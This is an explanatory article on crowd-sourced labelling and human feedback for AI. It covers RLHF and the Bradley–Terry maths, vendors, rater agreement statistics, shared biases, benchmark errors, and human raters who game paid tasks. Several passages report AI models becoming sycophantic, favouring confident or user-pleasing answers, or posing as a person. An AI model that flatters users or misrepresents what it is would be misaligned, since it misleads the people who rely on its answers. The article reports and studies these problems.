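# Crowd-sourced data labelling and human feedback for AI: rater quality, gaming and working conditions

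## How do human judgements get into an AI system, and who supplies them?

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements about data or a model's output that a developer uses to train or test the model. For example, a person might mark the bicycles in a photograph, say which of two chatbot answers reads better, or notice that a draft contract lacks a termination clause. People who make these judgements are raters, whether or not they are paid. Data workers are people who are paid to rate or to review other raters' work. Hundreds of thousands of people do such work, most of them through a vendor, a company such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor that recruits data workers and sells what they produce to AI developers.

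Developers need human raters because pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, gives the model no particular leaning towards helpful answers over useless or vicious ones. In this stage the model learns to predict the next words across an enormous body of text, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that a pre-trained model tends to reproduce whatever patterns its text contained, including harmful ones. The other qualities developers want, such as tact or knowing when to stop, are hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy for a person to recognise. Developers therefore pay people to make many thousands of these judgements.

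### The kinds of work

The reporter Josh Dzieza interviewed more than thirty data workers, whose jobs had surprisingly little in common, for *You Could Be Next*, which The Verge and New York magazine published in March 2026. 凤凰网 published a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

Labelling is the oldest kind, and people still do it. A former online tutor whom Dzieza calls Ernest listens to minute-long recordings of conversation at a tenth of their normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, where each speaker starts and stops. Nobody has told him the purpose, but he guesses that it will help a voice assistant take turns more naturally. Other people make up questions that a user might ask a chatbot and then write the ideal answer, which the trade calls a golden output. Some also write out every step that led them to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. This "reasoning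 trace" gives a model something to imitate on similar tasks.

In a preference comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same request and says which is better. These comparisons are quick to make, and for several years they were the main way human taste got into chatbots.

Writing a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer, takes much longer, and a single task with its rubric can take hours. Often the developer wants rubrics only for problems that its models still get wrong, so the worker must first find such a problem, known as a stumper. Stumpers are hard to find because models fail in unexpected places. A model that can pass an advanced physics exam may tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that don't connect.

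Other people check this work. Some grade rubrics that others have written, and some use finished rubrics to grade chatbot answers. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes what the companies want as, in effect, editorial work, which is about right for most of these jobs.

The most elaborate projects combine all these kinds of work. In Mercor's "world-building", teams of lawyers, bankers or personnel managers role-play a real office, with their own email accounts and calendars, and produce a hundred or more documents about an invented piece of business. In Dzieza's example, a fictional mining company is deciding whether to go into data centres. A second team uses the documents to devise tasks within the simulated firm that a model fails, then writes the rubrics and golden outputs for them.

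### From a rater's screen to the model

Project Lily is a programme in which OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described it for the news site 404 Media from leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and prompts. A contractor opens a dashboard, picks a task, and goes through three stages:

1. Read the real user's prompt, which may be a whole conversation.
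2. Summarise what the user seems to want.
3. Rate and critique a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated.

The second stage is probably there because a rater who has misread the request will reward the wrong answer, and a written summary lets somebody else see the misreading. The third stage follows OpenAI's instruction guides, one of which specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The company is also using the contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as a person.

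The dashboard hides the user's name but sometimes includes a summary of their past requests, which can mention where they may live. OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Some prompts ask ChatGPT to keep the matter to itself, so at least some users do not expect a human reader. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

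Suppose a user wants help with a message to a landlord about a leaking ceiling. Answer A is short and firm and gives a date for the repair. Answer B praises the user's courage, is three times as long and never mentions a date. The reviewer rates A above B. The rest of this example follows the standard published method, since OpenAI may well use Project Lily's ratings differently.

That recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne breaks it into four steps. First, people rank a model's outputs. Second, where several people have judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, which scores any possible answer. Fourth, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Rated answers convert easily into comparisons. For example, four answers with four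 different ratings make six pairs, each with one answer rated higher than the other.

The reward model is itself a neural network, usually a language model with its last layer altered so that it puts out a single number. The difficulty is that nobody ever gave the landlord message a number that means anything on its own. The reviewer only put A above B. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 bridges the gap. Write r_A and r_B for the two scores. Then

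P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

is the probability that a rater prefers A. If the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the exponential is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the probability comes to 1/1.37, about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to both scores would change nothing.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from raters' choices. For each recorded comparison, the developer computes the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's actual choice, then adjusts the network to raise it. The strength of the adjustment is one minus that probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a rater who picks A moves the scores apart with a strength of 0.27, and a rater who picks B moves them together with a strength of 0.73. Unexpected choices therefore count for more than expected ones,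 which is useful when the rater has noticed something the reward model missed but harmful when the rater was tired and made a mistake. When the scores differ by 3, mistakenly choosing the lower-scored answer once has as much effect as correctly choosing the higher-scored one about twenty times.

The formula also hides disagreement between raters, because it gives each answer a single score for everyone. If half of all raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart. A developer who wants to know about the split has to keep the individual judgements and look at them separately.

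Once the reward model is trained, the raters are no longer needed. The chatbot writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human sees most of these answers, which keeps costs down because a modest number of human judgements steers a very large amount of training.

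It is also the weak point, because the reward model has only learnt from answers of the sort that raters saw. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

where β sets how strict the penalty is. Take an answer that scores 3.0 and that the chatbot has become twenty times as likely to write. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the answer nets 2.7. A popular shortcut called direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and adjusts the chatbot on the comparisons directly. It still leans on the Bradley–Terry formula, with the chatbot's own change in probabilities standing in for the score.

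Coyne's paper is mostly about what a verdict like the reviewer's on the landlord message should count as, and it offers three answers. Raters may be *extending* the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them whenever they like. Raters may be supplying *evidence*, about facts or about what the community thinks, and a designer who ignores good evidence is being irrational. Or raters may have *authority*, so that their decision gives the designer a reason to act even if the designer thinks it mistaken. According to Coyne, a lone rater lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and a developer that has agreed to listen.

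Project Lily looks mostly like extension, because OpenAI writes the guide on what an excellent answer is. It looks partly like evidence where the reviewer works out what the user meant, but nothing about it resembles authority. People who want participatory oversight, in which members of the public help judge, steer or check AI systems, have to decide whether they want the public's evidence or its authority, because the two require different recruits and different checks. For example, high agreement between raters is a good sign if they are all trying to establish the same fact, but it is not particularly desirable in a group meant to represent a divided population.

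### From Mechanical Turk to the expert rubric

The modern market for small human judgements dates from 2005, when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could pay strangers small sums to do short tasks. Its most famous product in AI is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. They gathered pictures from web searches and had several Mechanical Turk workers vote to confirm what each one showed. The collection grew to about fourteen million images. In 2012 a neural network trained on part of it won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and much of the field concluded that large labelled datasets were worth paying for.

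These labels had right answers, more or less, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asked raters to judge things that might not. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated figure and asked which looked closer to a backflip. After about 900 comparisons the figure could do one, although nobody had managed to write a satisfactory formula for a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in InstructGPT, with about forty contractors who wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. ChatGPT, released at the end of that year, was built in much the same way.

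Scale AI was the leading vendor of this period. According to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, it had reached a valuation of nearly $14 billion by using hundreds of thousands of workers worldwide to label data for driverless cars, online shops and chatbots. When its customers decided to teach their chatbots to code, Scale suddenly needed software engineers, and it asked Mercor, a small recruiting firm, for a thousand of them. Three nineteen-year-olds had founded Mercor in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies. After Mercor's engineers began complaining about missed pay, Brendan Foody, one of the founders, decided to sell directly to the AI developers instead of through Scale.

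According to Dzieza, people in the industry had begun to worry by early 2025 that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on ratings were very good at sounding clever but still not reliable enough for much serious work. This is roughly what one would expect. A layman comparing two answers about inheritance tax can tell which is better written but not which is correct, so the reward model learns to score the quality of the writing. Coding was the exception, and it turned out to be the first sign of a wider change. A computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model can improve by trial and error without human involvement.

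Few other professions have a test like that, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what counts as a good job. For example, a tax lawyer's rubric for a question about selling an inherited house might give five points for measuring the gain from the house's value at the date of death, three for giving the filing deadline, and two for asking where the seller lives. An answer that starts from the wrong value cannot score more than five out of ten, however well it is written. A person or another AI model can do the grading, so the developer can use a rubric that took the lawyer an afternoon to score any number of new answers, whereas a preference comparison judges only one pair.

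The lawyer still supplies the human judgement, but by writing the list of criteria instead of judging each answer. A model gets no credit for any strength the lawyer forgot to list.

Vendors promote this change, which benefits them. Brendan Foody, whose company sells rubrics, argued in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that AI labs need rubrics more than raw text. But the hiring supports his claim. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard students to teach a model to compose and with former investment bankers to teach it Wall Street's entry-level tasks. Dzieza found vendors advertising for chefs, archivists, police sergeants, private detectives and a specialist in the humour of young North American teenagers. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train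 Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, and that data annotator ranked fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States.

Experts have joined the older workforce without replacing it. The same 30% figure means that most people on Prolific are not experts, and Project Lily had hundreds of contractors rating ordinary chat in September 2026.

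### Who sells the judgements

There are usually several layers between an AI developer and the workers who produce its data. The developer orders a certain kind of data from a vendor. The vendor recruits workers, sometimes through another firm, and puts them on a platform that assigns tasks and records the time they spend. Reviewers, who are often data workers themselves, check the finished work before it goes to the developer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the middlemen.

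One of Dzieza's interviewees, an out-of-work content marketer given the pseudonym Katya, answered a LinkedIn advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles. It led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her CV. Some weeks later she received an offer, along with a contract, a background check and monitoring software for her computer. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and criteria, which other workers then reviewed. Her managers referred only to "the client". Data workers who figure out the client's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. Some are so nervous about breaking this rule that they invent code names for the project code names, such as calling a project named Raven "Poe" on public forums.

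This secrecy protects the developers' plans. It also means that raters often don't know what their judgements are for, which makes it difficult to weigh them carefully.

Mercor has the most recent public figures of any vendor. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claimed a network of more than five million experts. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals, roughly one in 170 of the network, work on its platform in a given week. This smaller figure better reflects the size of the workforce. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times feature, also reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day.

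*Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports Foody's statement that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. "Annualised" means one month's revenue times twelve, so June brought in about $167 million. Revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. At $2 billion a year, that is about $3.7 million a day, so the company's claims are at least consistent with one another.

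Other vendors disclose less. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 contributors with at least a college degree, which is again a count of registered people. For the contractors who review ChatGPT conversations, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) refers to agencies that manage more than 10,000 people.

There are few buyers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab, and companies that build AI models accounted for about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not returned by July, when *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) listed the loss of Meta as a customer among the harms from the breach.

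Scale has had a rougher time. Its founder, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta in 2025. A year later, the company hired a cloud-computing executive and turned towards ordinary business customers, as Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*. In early December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves the leading AI labs. Scale told reporters that it was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to suit customers' changing needs, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

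Mercor is making a similar shift from a stronger position. It expects model-building companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and banks and other large firms to supply the rest. In July it also bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds replicas of office software in which AI agents can practise. Some researchers think this kind of practice will replace human feedback for certain tasks, as running the code already has for programming. Somebody still has to decide what counts as doing a task properly, and for now Mercor is hiring people to write the criteria.

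## How often do honest raters agree, and how often are they right?

Two careful people who compare the same pair of chatbot answers pick the same one roughly seven times in ten. OpenAI's contractors agreed at about that rate in 2022, and so did a panel of experts in 2026. Whether that rate is good depends partly on how often they would have agreed by chance. It also doesn't show how often raters are right, since they can agree on something false and can be right more often than they agree.

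### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is easy to understand but overstates how much the raters have in common, because two people who toss coins over every pair of answers will still match half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

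Chance agreement is the rate at which raters would match if each gave each answer as often as before but ignored the item being rated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, which is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

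High raw agreement can mean very little when most items get the same label. If two raters each mark 90% of chatbot replies as harmless, they will agree by chance on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim of 85% agreement on safety labels without also knowing what share of the items were harmless.

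For three or more raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance across the whole group. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the convention that a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 counts as "moderate", though they admitted that the boundaries of their bands were arbitrary.

Agreement can also give a rough estimate of accuracy, under strong assumptions. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the other. Two raters match when both are right or both are wrong, so

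agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. At 63% agreement, the figure is about 76%. Each rater is right more often than the two agree because a mistake by either one can make them disagree.

The assumptions often fail, though. Some comparisons have no right answer, and raters who share a misconception will agree on a wrong answer.

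### Agreement rates since 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) reported that its contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI had chosen them partly for how closely their rankings matched its researchers' own, so they were not a random sample of the public. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, researchers also agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

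Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant reported about 63% agreement between its staff and its crowd workers. For a balanced choice between two options, that is a kappa of only 0.26. Anthropic still used those judgements to train a useful assistant, because a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons and independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

Experts had similar difficulty with a harder task, comparing long reports that AI systems had written in answer to research questions. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.41), and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was highest on law and regulation, at 0.50, and lowest on the arts, at 0.35. Taste probably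 explains part of that gap, but it can't explain most of the disagreement, because even on legal topics agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect.

The same paper mistakenly treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model that learns from these labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. This mistake is common. The rate at which raters agree is a lower bound on what the best possible predictor could achieve, because that predictor matches a rater at least as often as a second rater does. Suppose that on every pair 80% of raters prefer answer A. Two random raters will then agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), while a model that always picks A will match a random rater 80% of the time. The paper's model therefore had more room to improve than the paper concluded. By the same reasoning, a model score above the human agreement rate isn't necessarily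 suspicious.

A shared rubric should raise agreement, because "does the answer give the filing deadline?" leaves less room for dispute than "which answer is better?" Recent papers offer less evidence for this than they appear to, since several compare experts with an AI judge instead of with each other. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), eight trained annotators and an AI judge gave the same verdict on 3,685 of 3,864 rubric items, or 95.4%. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts matched an AI judge on an average of 80.1% of their ratings, over a total of 6,075 ratings. The cancer rubrics were written for individual patients over the course of their illness, which may have left more to the grader's judgement.

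Neither figure measures how often two experts would agree. If two experts each match the same judge on 80% of the same items, they could agree with each other on anywhere from 60% to 100% of them. Both figures are also raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance. When a model meets most of a rubric's criteria, any two graders can easily match.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared human graders with each other and found much less agreement. For each of ten business cases, three graders wrote their own rubrics and used them to score the same answers. Their scores came within ten percentage points of each other in 46.7% of pairs, probably 14 of 30, which is too few for the exact percentage to mean much. The scores differed because some graders split the task into many small criteria and others into a few large ones, and because they gave partial credit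 at different points. Rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' rubrics for the same case differed by an average of 3.6 criteria.

Rubrics can make grading consistent once everyone has the same list, but experts still disagree about what belongs on it. A developer who buys one rubric from one tax lawyer never sees this disagreement.

### Why honest raters disagree

Raters who make an honest effort can still disagree because some of them made mistakes or lacked the necessary knowledge, because the instructions were poor, or because they want different things. Any mixture of these causes could produce a kappa of 0.4. To separate them, researchers have to hold some of them fixed.

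The GPQA test gives a fairly clean measure of both slips and missing knowledge. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the right field answered 65% correctly. When the researchers left out clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards, the score rose to 74%, so slips accounted for about nine points. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely. Blind guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

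People without the relevant expertise therefore scored about 31 points lower, and time and a search engine did little to make up for the lack of expertise. This suggests that ordinary raters can't reliably check specialised answers just by being more careful.

*RubricBench* (2026) tested how instructions affect accuracy by having people choose between pairs of answers using two kinds of rubric. They chose correctly 92% of the time with rubrics that people had written, but 61% of the time with rubrics that Google's Gemini model had generated. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so Gemini's rubrics removed about three-quarters of the raters' advantage over chance. When Gemini did the same task, its accuracy fell from 83% with the human-written rubrics to 54% with the generated ones.

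The 61% resulted from criteria that picked out the wrong things, not from raters becoming careless between conditions. A manager who saw only that figure might well have fired the raters without changing the rubric.

Even without other causes of disagreement, raters still differ in values and taste. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tried to remove those other causes in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They recruited four computer science undergraduates who cared about language technology, gave them clear guidelines and unlimited time, and let them ask the researchers for clarification. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, and rated features such as reasoning and writing style separately.

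Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the feature and on which two models the students were comparing. The twenty figures average about 0.06, barely above chance. Both the highest and the lowest came from judgements of reasoning, which one might have expected to be the least subjective feature. The study is small, and some of the variation must be noise. Even so, the four students hardly agreed, although they were keen, had every chance to clarify the task, and were presumably more alike than four random members of the public.

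Google researchers built the DICES dataset (2023) with a larger and more varied group of raters to show whether disagreement is related to raters' social groups. In one part, 123 American raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In another, 173 raters from the United States and India each judged a share of 990 conversations, and each conversation received dozens of ratings.

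Ordinary labelling projects use far fewer people per item, so they miss dissent. If 30% of the population would find a conversation unsafe, three random raters will all call it safe 34% of the time, and at least two of the three will call it safe 78% of the time. With 123 raters, the estimate of that 30% is usually within about eight points. A group that size also includes enough dissenters to see whether they tend to be, say, older or from a particular ethnic group. Follow-up analyses of DICES found that safety judgements did vary between demographic groups.

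PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links the survey answers of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The models' ranking depended on which participants the researchers counted.

A rater who disagrees with others about a drug dose has usually made an error, but disagreement among Coyne's representative raters is more like a difference in preference. Raters can disagree in both ways about most chatbot answers. A reply about vaccination, for example, contains facts to check and has a tone that people may reasonably like or dislike. A single overall preference doesn't show whether the rater was reacting to the facts or the tone.

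### Mistakes that raters share

Mistakes are harder to find when raters share a bias, because they agree more often and there is less disagreement to show that something needs checking. Adding more raters with the same bias makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

Confident wording makes factual errors harder for raters to spot. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Crowd workers marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers checked the same answers more carefully. The crowd workers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers. A reward model trained on such ratings will score a wrong answer higher when it is worded confidently.

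Raters also tend to prefer answers that match the user's stated views, as Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found when they analysed existing preference data. Raters' own beliefs can affect their labels too. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. If a developer recruits raters mainly from one part of society, the whole pool may share the same bias.

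Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review these findings about sycophancy and beliefs and propose another bias, which nobody has yet tested. They suspect that people who work under stress for long periods begin to favour different answers, perhaps ones that offer quick and strong emotional reassurance. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer's score depends on the rater's state as well as on the answer, and the reward model learns an average over the raters' states.

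Suppose rested raters prefer a frank answer to a soothing one 60% of the time, and strained raters prefer it only 40% of the time. If strained raters supply 70% of the labels, the frank answer is chosen in 46% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the soothing one higher. If strain instead pushed different raters in different directions, much of its effect would average out. The hypothesis therefore depends on many raters shifting the same way, which is plausible where they share a workload, a manager and a pay system.

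Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their paper a hypothesis and an audit framework, and so far there is no direct evidence for the hypothesis. They make five predictions, some of which need data that only companies hold, and outline a pilot study on publicly available models. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label violent or abusive material, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. The strain might carry over if the same people move between the two jobs.

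The pilot could show whether models have the suspected style, but it would be hard to tell from the results where the style came from. A model may be soothing because tired raters liked soothing answers, or because its developer asked for them. OpenAI's guide for Project Lily, for example, tells raters to look for appropriate warmth. A vendor could test the effect of tiredness more directly by giving the same raters comparable pairs of answers at the start and end of a hard shift and checking whether their choices change.

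### Errors in expert-written tests

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known attempt to avoid most of these problems by paying experts to write questions with fixed answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in January 2025, with 2,500 very hard questions from nearly a thousand contributors, most of them academics. Reviewers did not have to check a contributor's full reasoning if that would take them more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

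The makers' selection method probably raised the error rate. A question reached human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed it, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers and the models can solve 70% of the sound ones, the filter removes 665 sound questions and keeps 285, along with all 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5% to about 15% before any reviewer looks at the questions. The "stumpers" that vendors pay experts to find go through the same kind of filter, so they deserve the same suspicion.

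In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for reading scientific literature, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published research. It used human review and AI analysis, and found that about 29% of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. Chemists predict that it would be solid and fairly reactive. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

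The exam's makers responded by commissioning their own reviews and adding the results to their paper. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement with the official answers at 15.4% across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The estimate rises to 25% under a looser rule that counts a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissents. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how each side combined reviewers' opinions. Even 15.4% is high for an exam, because a student who knew everything would score only about 85% if all of those official answers were wrong. The makers also promised a continually updated version called HLE-Rolling.

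Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, audited the whole exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, and "uncertain" means that the reviewers couldn't reach a conclusion, so the results don't show that nearly three-quarters of the exam was faulty.

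Of the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 37% had official answers that were definitely wrong, and few were undecidable. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers could not reach a verdict on roughly two-thirds or more of the questions that failed.

One computer science question shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a difference of interpretation. It was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often the draft is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was less than 100%, because the two steps run slightly different calculations on the chip and get slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. An engineer could still defend the original answer, since real chips do produce those small differences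 and the question didn't specify whether it was about the algorithm or the hardware.

The corrections raised the models' scores substantially. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43% on the full set, and from 14% to 52% on the questions where the wording or official answer had changed. Part of that gain came from how the auditors picked questions to review, because they had used models' answers as one sign that a question needed attention. Alibaba had an interest in the result, but its model gained about eight points, no more than its rivals did.

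The original makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, they cleaned up the questions with help from research communities and kept 1,000, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The company now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and warns that scores on it are not directly comparable with its earlier results on the full exam.

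## How do paid workers game the tasks?

Some raters aren't trying to give a good judgement. Gaming means getting pay, access or influence without giving the judgement the buyer asked for. Paid workers who game tasks nearly always do it to earn more money for less effort.

### When cheating pays

In purely financial terms, cheating on a task pays when

value of the effort saved > chance of detection × cost of detection

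In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarise a medical abstract. They expected the job to take about four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. If a chatbot cut that to one minute, it would save a worker three minutes, worth 75 cents at that rate. If the only penalty were losing the dollar, workers would gain from cheating unless checks caught more than 75% of cheats, which would take more checking than most buyers could afford.

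If the vendor also closes the account of anyone it catches, a worker who expected to earn another $300 from that account loses $301 by being caught. Catching one cheat in 400 is then enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. But if the worker can buy a replacement account for $70, the vendor has to catch more than one in a hundred. Deterrence therefore depends at least as much on how valuable and hard to replace an account is as on how often the vendor checks the work.

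False accusations also weaken deterrence, because workers who may be banned even if they are honest have less to lose by cheating. If 1% of faked tasks and 0.8% of honest ones lead to a ban, cheating adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk. For the $301 account, that is an expected loss of about 60 cents, less than the 75 cents gained. Vendors do make such mistakes. Scale AI's internal spreadsheets labelled some workers as cheating and listed others as mistakenly banned, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

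The formula leaves out conscience, and many people work honestly even when nobody is checking. It also fits hourly pay less well, because a worker paid by the hour gains little by finishing early but can still put in less effort.

### Random and hurried answers

Preference comparisons are unusually easy to fake. A rater who picks at random without reading the two answers will match an honest rater about half the time, and honest raters agree with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing from one comparison. To distinguish a random rater from an honest one with a 5% risk of error in each direction, a vendor would need about 45 comparisons that an honest rater had also judged.

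The best evidence of careless answering comes from online surveys, which draw on some of the same platforms as AI labelling. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich estimates that 5% to 10% of responses are junk, depending on the platform. This is an expert's rule of thumb, but it is more believable than a 2022 report by two researchers that fewer than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. Sulik objected that they had used raw data, counted people who never finished, and treated a failed attention check as proof of a bot. People also fail these checks because their minds wander, especially during a long, dull survey that pays badly.

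### Scale AI's Bulba project

Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024 is the best-documented case of gaming at a large vendor. The project, called Bulba Experts, was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields to train Google's chatbot, then called Bard. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about the project in 2025, and Landymore summarised the findings for the news site Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

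Between March 2023 and April 2024, according to those documents, contributors submitted large amounts of what Scale called spam. The term covered gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", in which workers had a chatbot write the reasoning that Google was paying people to supply. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that another team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, and that there weren't enough people to track them all down. Former contractors said that many spammers were paid, and that some of those Scale removed came back by disguising their internet connection.

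False credentials were part of the problem. The client required certain degrees for some of the work, but the former queue manager said nobody verified them. A former contributor said Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe". ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes the same contributor's complaint, from the Inc. article, that there was "no authentication at the beginning".

Scale's countermeasures were crude. It told supervisors to run suspicious entries through ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. In memos, it also told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such bans punish honest workers in those countries and give them a new reason to fake their location.

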